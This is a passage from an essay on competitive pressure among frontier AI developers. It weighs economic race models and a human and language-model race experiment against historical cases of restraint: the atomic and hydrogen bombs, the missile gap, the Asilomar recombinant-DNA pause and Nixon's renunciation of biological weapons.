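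Secrecy is another obstacle, because AI companies use some models internally before releasing them, and a rival may learn of an advance only months later. A firm that breaks an agreed pace could race unseen until then. If safety research moves at half of full speed, six months of secret racing puts the firm ahead by as much as three months of full-speed development. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it can't close the gap. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if rivals discover a breach soon enough.

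The delay must be shorter when the danger is smaller. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest delay at which pacing still works by about 85 percent. Firms that see only a moderate danger therefore need to know much more about each other than firms that see a serious one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

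This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once. They can't respond to what they learn afterwards, so knowing that a rival is close can only make them more reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so they can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves, provided they can see it. Real labs are more like these firms in this respect, so openness between them is more likely to help than the older model implies, at least if they are already trying to keep a common pace.

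In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) is much more pessimistic and argues that even an enormous shared danger won't slow a race. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of disaster whoever deploys an advanced system first, and a disaster does each competitor an amount of harm D. A competitor that deploys first has a 90 percent chance of the prize and an expected loss of 0.1D. If it lets its rival deploy first, it has the same expected loss and no prize. Deploying first is therefore better by 90 percent of the prize's value, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, and concludes that competitors will deploy even when they expect a net loss from doing so. For the same reason, he expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings.

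The result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If waiting made the rival wait too, the danger would fall and D would no longer cancel. Tan assumes, in effect, a strong version of "someone else will build it", in which the other developer is ready now and its system is just as dangerous. His model shows what follows from that belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. He contrasts his model with an earlier one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which competitors choose before the race begins and can sustain mutual restraint if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of being first. One remedy he proposes is to give the loser part of the prize, which would work in the example because it shrinks the only remaining difference between winning and losing.

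### One lab's restraint against a common rule

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how many months a race might save or add. In its model, three labs go through a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Takeoff lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

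Gan assumes the 18 months and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe during a race, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and adjusts the reward for arriving early until that becomes their best choice. The model produces the 69 months from these inputs, so the comparison describes one scenario and doesn't forecast either figure.

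| What the labs do | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at each of the others | about 20 months at the others | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

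The 69-month rule leaves almost no capability research at first, though even a tiny share eventually adds up because computing power in the model doubles every six months. This rule is closer to a halt than to what most people would call pacing. The rule that allows a year's delay is milder and has a smaller effect.

Gan explains the labs' haste by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard that accumulates over the whole takeoff before they would accept it. A total hazard of about 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Labs under a common rule accept the month if it lowers this total by at least 0.0025, which covers the cost of waiting longer for their money. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much, for two reasons. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which alone raises the required reduction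 to 0.0075. The rest of the increase comes from the lab's lower chance of winning the commercial prize if it delays.

No single figure measures how much of the danger comes from the contest, because the result depends on the order in which Gan changes his model. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the contest accounts for only 39 percent. For a version that starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, Gan reports 69 and 20 percent.

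When one lab slows to 0.06 percent on its own, it achieves 27 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. Gan stresses how little this is compared with the common rule, but the risk still falls from 75 to 57 percent, which would be an extraordinary effect for one company to have. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the rivals would finish only about two months later than in a full race. The restrained lab would therefore be wrong to say that its restraint changed nothing, even though others would build the technology nearly as fast.

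Most of that benefit depends on how the model divides the danger among the labs. Each lab accounts for a third of the total hazard, so when one nearly stops, the total falls by nearly a third. Even if the other two hadn't slowed at all, the probability of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm, so if one of two equal firms paused and the other raced on, the danger would be as great as before. Gan's assumption fits accidents that could happen separately at any lab, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits a danger that arises as soon as anyone reaches a certain capability. People may disagree about the value of one company's restraint because they fear different kinds of danger.

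The rivals' reaction can also vary. In Gan's example, they slow down because, with one competitor out of contention, each gains less from another month's lead. If the prize were smaller relative to what the companies are worth without it, a slight slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up.

Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, since no lab could get ahead. He warns that real publication comes late, leaves some research private and helps foreign rivals. Labs would partly offset a requirement for more safety work by racing harder. If each lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, capability research would rise to 75 percent and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord, which leaves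 each company free to choose its speed, won't slow the race.

### People and language models in a race

These results all follow from assumptions about what developers want. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed what people did in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A Safe move advanced a player by one step and an Unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher payoff in every round, whatever the opponent did.

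The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, or the players split it if they were level. A winner who had played Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything, but a loser faced no such risk. The winner's maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and the actual risk was that maximum times the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

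Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general appetite for risk to predict Unsafe moves. But players chose Unsafe about equally often at both risk levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task didn't significantly predict how they played.

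The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model had predicted. The test statistics indicate that this group played Unsafe more often than the others, although one figure caption states the reverse. The size of the risk may therefore matter when the risk is very low. But the researchers recruited these players later, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the result.

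The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players responded to each other. In one of their analyses, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just played Unsafe. This resembles the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The higher odds don't prove that one player's move caused the next, because both moves also reflected earlier play.

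The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimates have the opposite sign, with those who were ahead choosing Unsafe slightly more often.

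A more basic problem is that nobody played without a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people take more risks. Unsafe paid more in every round, so people playing alone might have chosen it often too. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models discussed above are mostly about disasters that harm everyone.

Fernández Domingos and Han also worked with a larger team that gave the same game to language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in races with two to five players. The models had no common strategy. Some chose Unsafe about equally often overall but responded quite differently to risk or to an opponent's last move, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but were poor at tracking the state of the game or calculating expected payoffs.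 Presenting the same game in an equivalent form could also change the models' later moves. Pham and colleagues call the findings exploratory and don't treat the models as substitutes for human players. The models are even less suitable as substitutes for the managers of an AI company.

### What the models leave out

Each firm in these models is a single decision-maker with one fixed aim. A real AI company has executives, a board, investors and researchers who may want different things. When engineers threaten to leave, or investors refuse to pay for another training run, the company's best choice changes for reasons that are not in the models. Governments are also absent, except as the unexplained source of a common rule. The number of competitors is fixed, so nobody can found a new company after a dispute with an existing one.

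The models also assume that the firms agree about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's firms both know the hazard, and Gan's labs all use the same estimate. Real executives disagree widely. Zuckerberg's view that each lab has enough reason to go no faster than it safely can would be roughly correct if the hazard were high and every lab knew it. But a lab that thought the hazard was low would race, and a lab that thought it was high might then race only because its competitor did. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change how the labs behave even if their goals stayed the same.

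Nobody has measured the hazard, or how much one company minds another's success. The models therefore can't show whether today's labs would keep a common pace if each expected the others to, and certainly can't show that any particular executive had no choice. But they do show which facts would matter: how far ahead the leader is, how soon rivals can detect a change of pace, and whether the danger comes from every lab or only from the most capable.

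A company can be wrong about these facts, and a mistake can do as much harm as a real rival. For example, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses a safety level of 0.4 when its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.05, it will choose 0.1, and the probability of disaster will rise from 60 to 90 percent.

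## The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

In the models, a developer that wrongly thinks a rival is close behind takes unnecessary risks. The United States twice rushed to build nuclear weapons because of a similar mistake, first about a German atomic bomb and later about Soviet missiles. In between, it decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union did build one too. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often have one of these decisions in mind.

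### The race with Germany

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After German scientists split the uranium atom, he helped write the letter that Einstein signed in 1939, because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In October 1941 President Roosevelt approved the atomic programme that became the Manhattan Project. The programme took 0.4 percent of American national output in its peak year, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay for people who work on the risks of AI.

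American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, largely because of the Americans' own progress. As they became convinced that a bomb was feasible, they supposed that the Germans had reached the same conclusion, perhaps sooner. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that June that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had seen no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did.

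The Germans did, but they judged the task to be harder. In the same month Germany's leaders decided against a large bomb programme, which would have taken three or four years and used materials and workers that the war effort needed elsewhere. The Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Compton was right about what the Germans were able to do, but he wrongly inferred that they would do it.

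By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. The British could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, its leading physicist, and they saw no factories large enough to make a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final while reports of German uranium supplies and early German interest remained unexplained. He had some reason for caution, since failing to find a programme doesn't prove that none exists. But by that standard, little short of a German surrender could have ended the race.

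Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of them that the country had been in a race. That November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, studied captured documents, laboratories and samples of river water. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unsure until the following spring.

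### Work without its original reason

By then the Americans had found other uses for the bomb. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told Roosevelt as early as June 1943 that the project's emphasis would shift if the United States meant to use the bomb against Japan. The aim gradually changed from deterring Hitler from using an atomic bomb to attacking Japan, which had no bomb and no serious programme to build one. Nobody had to argue for the project afresh, because the laboratories and factories were already running and could serve either aim.

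Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, did object. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat also concluded that if the Americans needed this long to build a bomb, his fear that the Germans would be first was groundless. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

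No other scientist at Los Alamos left for this reason. The explanation Rotblat heard most often for staying was scientific curiosity. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work. These are one man's recollections after forty years, and he may have had other motives for leaving. Still, he does not list the fear that Germany might get the bomb first among the reasons for staying, although that fear had brought many of these scientists to the project.

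Secrecy kept Rotblat's decision to leave from influencing anyone else. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a file accusing him of spying, then conceded that it was worthless, but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. Rotblat told them instead that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. One physicist could hardly delay the bomb by leaving, and many could not easily have left together when they could not discuss it.

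Scientists in Chicago tried to influence how the government used the bomb. On 2 June 1945 Compton briefed his staff on the findings of the committee advising the government about it, which set off a flurry of activity among them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Seven of them, led by James Franck, finished a report nine days later. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason to build the bomb so fast. Germany had surrendered a month earlier. They predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of a nuclear weapon, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before considering its use on Japan.

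The report also argued that even if arms control was hopeless and a race was inevitable, the United States should delay the start of the race. Other governments would be reluctant to join while they had to guess whether the bomb worked, and the American lead would grow in the meantime. Franck and his colleagues expected the objection that Congress and the public would want a return on the money spent. They answered that the country had large stocks of poison gas it did not use, and that public opinion supported this restraint. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August, without a demonstration.

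*Are you really in a race?* suggests that without the scientists' fear of Germany, nuclear weapons might have arrived a decade later. By then Stalin would have been dead, and governments might have found it easier to agree on controls. The decade is a guess, but governments would probably have struggled to justify spending so much on an unproven weapon in peacetime. Franck and colleagues pointed out that British, French and Soviet physicists already understood the basic science, so the bomb's eventual arrival was close to certain. But its arrival in 1945 depended on heavy spending to counter a German threat that was receding just as most of the spending began.

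### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a group of American scientists and politicians pressed for the fastest possible development of a far more powerful weapon, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, and the Super would use one to set off the fusion of light nuclei. Its designers could make the explosion larger simply by adding fuel. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, people had been working on the theory for seven years, but at low priority and without practical results. The Soviet test made this work urgent, though the test should not have been much of a surprise. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had estimated that a Soviet bomb would take four or five years, and it took four years and six weeks.

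The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. They gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but objected that the bomb could destroy hundreds of square miles at once and would inevitably kill vast numbers of civilians.

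They disagreed about what kind of restraint to recommend. Six of them wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to never building the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the president to call the programme wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge against it. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

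The majority also answered the argument that the Soviets might build the Super anyway. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviets, and that if the Soviets ever used the weapon, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. This is an unusual reply to "someone else will build it", because it accepts that someone might but denies that coming second would be a disaster. The reply depended on having those atomic bombs, and the same report recommended studying how to produce more of them and adapting them for the battlefield.

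Lewis Strauss, a member of the Commission, thought the risk unacceptable. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he warned that if the United States alone renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union could easily become the only country with it. The Commission normally decided which weapons to develop after consulting the Department of Defense, but it sent this question to the president in a memorandum reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman had apparently first heard of the Super only that October. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes him as complaining, in these or similar words, that the military was "blitzing" him into it, but adds that he seems to have had little doubt about what he would have to decide.

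On 31 January 1950, in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The word "continue" made a new commitment sound routine. In a letter to the Commission's chairman that day (listed in an archive as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*), he told the Commission to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was technically feasible.

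The president's advisers wondered whether the United States could find out if a hydrogen bomb would work without also deciding to have one. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council review of strategy that Truman ordered on the same day, quotes a document that raises the question of whether a programme to establish feasibility would prejudge the more fundamental decisions. The General Advisory Committee had already said that nobody could be sure a design worked without building and exploding it, so the United States would have made a hydrogen bomb by the time it knew that it could.

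### "Technically sweet"

Technical success can't explain Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, because there hadn't been any. Seven months later, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still judged it impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible or made economic sense. Competition with the Soviet Union, however, had changed since the years when the work had low priority. *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010) reports that British and American intelligence had also discovered that Klaus Fuchs, a senior scientist in the American nuclear programme, was a Soviet spy.

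Feasibility mattered more to the people who had opposed the hydrogen bomb. In 1951 Edward Teller, its leading advocate, found a much more promising approach with help from others, and Oppenheimer's opposition faded. Oppenheimer explained why in 1954, at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, where he was accused of holding back the weapon. He testified that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He said that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success, as they had with the atomic bomb.

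Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI models possible, said in 2023 that he used to paraphrase the remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but no longer did.

The line makes technology sound harder to resist than the testimony around it does. Oppenheimer had just said that the committee's objection in 1949 was that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". He then doubted that its report would have had the same tone if the members had known what they knew by early 1951. A better design would not obviously weaken a moral objection, but he gave part of the reason later in the hearing. With his later knowledge, he said, the committee would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. If Americans could find a good design, so could the Soviets. Feasibility therefore changed his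 view partly by changing what he expected the Soviets to do. He was also defending his reputation before people who distrusted his earlier opposition, which gave him a reason to play it down.

According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952 and the Soviets tested theirs in 1955. The committee's majority had not been certain that the Soviets could build one within ten years, but they did it in six, so Strauss had judged their ability better. In 1949 Oppenheimer believed that the Soviets mostly imitated American work, but by 1954 he thought the United States had probably never had the power to stop them. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and carried on. Truman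 could still have refused to build the hydrogen bomb and relied on atomic bombs, as his advisers proposed, but he would probably have had to accept that the Soviets would get it first.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later a panel of American advisers claimed in the Gaither Report that the Soviets were pulling ahead in missiles. By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961, with thousands to follow. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack.

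A new intelligence estimate in 1961 contradicted this. *Are you really in a race?* relies on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In his account, the Soviets had four operational intercontinental missiles, all at one site, and the United States had about forty, so the gap was in America's favour.

American intelligence had made a similar mistake about bombers a few years earlier. Between 1954 and 1957 it predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 of their main new bomber in 1956 and built only 93 in all, and it could not reach the continental United States.

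Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake about missiles by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". He presumably hoped to frighten the United States without paying for the missiles, and he gave it a reason to build more of its own. But the analysts also repeated Compton's error by assuming that the Soviets would build hundreds of missiles after their first test because they could. When Ellsberg saw the new estimate, he reasoned that if the Soviets had passed up their only chance of a crippling first strike, they were probably not pursuing the plan of world conquest that he and his colleagues had attributed to them.

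Ellsberg's colleagues at RAND were clever and sincere. Ellsberg himself worked seventy-hour weeks, reading secret studies until late at night, and declined the generous pension because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect it. More reading did not help, because nearly all the studies started from the same false estimate of Soviet missile numbers. Few outsiders could check that estimate, and the government classified the corrected one above Top Secret.

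Correcting the mistake did not calm the arms race. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, signalled to Moscow in a speech that Washington knew the truth about the missile gap. Khrushchev had offered a concession over Berlin four days earlier, and *Are you really in a race?* argues that the speech humiliated him and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The United States also kept building. By the late 1960s it had a thousand Minuteman missiles, although by then the Soviets were building in earnest too. The essay suggests that the false alarm brought forward the stockpiling of long-range missiles by about five years, which is plausible but hard to verify.

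### How far AI resembles these cases

The essay warns people who worry about AI that they could make the same mistake. They might come to believe in an "AGI gap", a rival's lead in building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work), and support a crash programme to close it, most likely out of fear of China, even if no gap existed. The warning is reasonable, but the essay's main examples are all races that rested on errors, so they don't show how often such fears are wrong. The essay also mentions an American estimate that erred in the other direction, by giving the Soviets a decade to build an atomic bomb.

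The warning applies less to companies than to states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell competing products, so each knows its rivals are real. They may still be wrong about how close a rival is, or about whether it would slow down if they did. Governments know less about each other's plans, and are more likely to mistake what another country can do for what it intends to do, as Compton did.

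AI and the hydrogen bomb also differ in who builds them. Truman could have refused the hydrogen bomb for the whole American programme, but no AI executive can refuse for a whole industry. A government can, however, bind the companies in its own country. Fermi and Rabi could offer the Soviet Union nothing stronger than a pledge.

AI companies are also less secretive than the Manhattan Project was. Rotblat had to hide his reasons for leaving, but Jacob Coxon could give his publicly when he left Anthropic. Outsiders can test a model once a company sells it, though not the models it keeps for internal use.

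Commercial revenue makes AI harder to give up. The General Advisory Committee could say that the Super had no known civilian use, so no company would have lost customers if the government had renounced it. An AI company that stops loses sales to its rivals, who can spend the revenue on their next models. Private investment has also reached the scale of a wartime project. *Are you really in a race?* calculates that a programme as large, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project in its peak year would cost about $84 billion a year. Anthropic alone raised almost that much when it listed its shares. Investors expect a return, much as Franck and colleagues thought Congress would.

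The race to build the atomic bomb seemed to have a clear finish line. In July 1945 the United States exploded a test device and had a weapon that nobody else had. But it went on to build hydrogen bombs and missiles, because after each success it had to consider what its rival would do next. AI capabilities grow more gradually, and it is hard to say which model would count as winning. There might be a finish line if recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, gave the leader a lead that nobody else could ever close. If it doesn't, a company should ask how much it would lose by coming second, as the committee's majority did in 1949.

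States can observe some weapons better than they can observe AI. Fermi and Rabi expected to detect a hydrogen bomb test from a distance, and by 1961 American intelligence could count missiles at a Soviet base. Large computing centres are also easy to see, but counting them shows only how much computing a rival could do. The same chips can train a more dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and an observer outside the building can't easily tell which they are doing.

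## Recombinant DNA and biological weapons: two attempts to hold back

People who think AI developers could hold back often cite two decisions about biology, even though a flask of bacteria is easier to hide than a hydrogen bomb test. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, and in 1974 geneticists stopped some of their own experiments. The Americans and the geneticists kept to their decisions, but the Soviet Union secretly built up its biological weapons.

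### The pause in gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one species and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to work with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students hoped to put its genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, heard of the plan in June 1971 and telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg consulted other colleagues and put off that part of the experiment.

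Two years later the technique became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that its ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way, and someone in the audience exclaimed that they could now combine any DNA. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the work. Berg met with a handful of colleagues in April 1974. He recalled Norton Zinder saying there that if the group had "any guts" it would ask other scientists to stop.

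In July, Berg's committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. It asked them only to think carefully before using other animal DNA. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium. He is not a neutral source, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account.

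About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions, and the biologist Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Berg later said the debate turned when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). The scientists no longer had to choose between banning everything and allowing everything. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, championed a second idea, which was to breed bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

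On the third evening, lawyers explained how the courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and mentioned that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over their rules. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five, including Watson, raised their hands against the final statement.

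The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment:

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that might create a spray |
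| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that might create a severe hazard to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

It also advised against some experiments for the time being at any level of containment, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

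The day after the conference, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. Formal guidelines took until the summer of 1976, by which time one NIH official had warned that the scientists waiting for them were "close to mutiny". The committee's first full draft was widely seen as weaker than the Asilomar statement. After 48 biologists signed a letter of protest, the committee tightened it. The final guidelines had four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the second biological level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

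Scientists at meetings in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears were groundless, and the NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

### Why the scientists complied

The NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, but it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its grants. The field was also small, its leading members knew one another, and many relied on the same suppliers. Singer's laboratory received a shipment of enzymes with a printed notice saying the company had supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the deferred experiments.

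A scientist would also have gained very little by breaking the moratorium in secret. Fredrickson points out that scientists are rewarded for being first to publish, and to publish they have to show others what they did. A scientist who ran a forbidden experiment could therefore get credit for it only by revealing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, by contrast, a firm can profit from a lead before anyone discovers it, so secrecy undermines a common pace.

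There was not yet much money at stake either. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the field's first big company, until 1976. OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* notes that the Asilomar rules were designed for academic research and that standards for industrial products came later. The rules soon came under commercial pressure. In 1977, San Francisco researchers racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The government also gained leverage over companies when the Food and Drug Administration was told to approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the guidelines.

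Scientists also had a selfish reason to comply. Congress was considering several bills to regulate their work, and the scientists preferred their own rules. None of the bills passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by the researcher Katja Grace, concludes that the conference plausibly averted regulation, but leaves open whether that was good for society.

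The committee's 1974 request for a moratorium reached every laboratory at once, so for some months it was not true that if one laboratory didn't do an experiment, another would. The committee had not known whether others would agree, since such a moratorium had no precedent. In effect, it had created a common rule without a law. This rule was much easier to keep than a ban, because it covered only some experiments and everyone expected it to be temporary.

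Grace's study also found that the dangers were effectively nonexistent, and that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. I don't think the pause was a mistake, even though it prevented no disaster, because the scientists had to decide before they had the evidence, and they said in their statement that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they feared. But we cannot learn from this case whether the rules would have contained a real danger, or whether scientists would have kept to them if doing so had set their work back by years.

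### What the meeting left out

Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, wrote an open letter to the conference saying that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the public should help make the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had invited one of the group's members, Jonathan Beckwith, but he couldn't come, and they turned down the younger colleague he suggested in his place. The public got a say later, when the NIH opened its meetings to comment and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings and imposed extra rules on local laboratories.

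Other critics say that the conference ignored the ethics of altering human genes, the effects of genetically modified crops and the possible use of the technique in weapons. Berg replied that these possibilities were still far off and that the participants first had to deal with the experiments they were about to do. His answer is fair for gene therapy and crops but less convincing for weapons, because the Soviet Union was already starting to use genetic engineering to develop them.

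Berg also doubted that the same kind of meeting would work for later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells. In 1975 the scientists acted before any entrenched opposition had formed, and nearly all of them wanted the research to continue. He expected such a conference to end in acrimony where people have large economic interests or irreconcilable values. AI companies in 2026 have far more money at stake than the biologists had.

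### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Government action may have made the participants less worried about weapons. Peterson notes that fear of biological warfare was fading by the early 1970s, as the United States and the Soviet Union made progress towards banning it. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon had announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. This restraint was unilateral, as he did not make it conditional on what the Soviet Union did.

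Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". There were also military reasons to give them up. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and an epidemic may spread to the side that started it. The United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are also comparatively cheap, so developing them risked showing poorer countries how to threaten a superpower.

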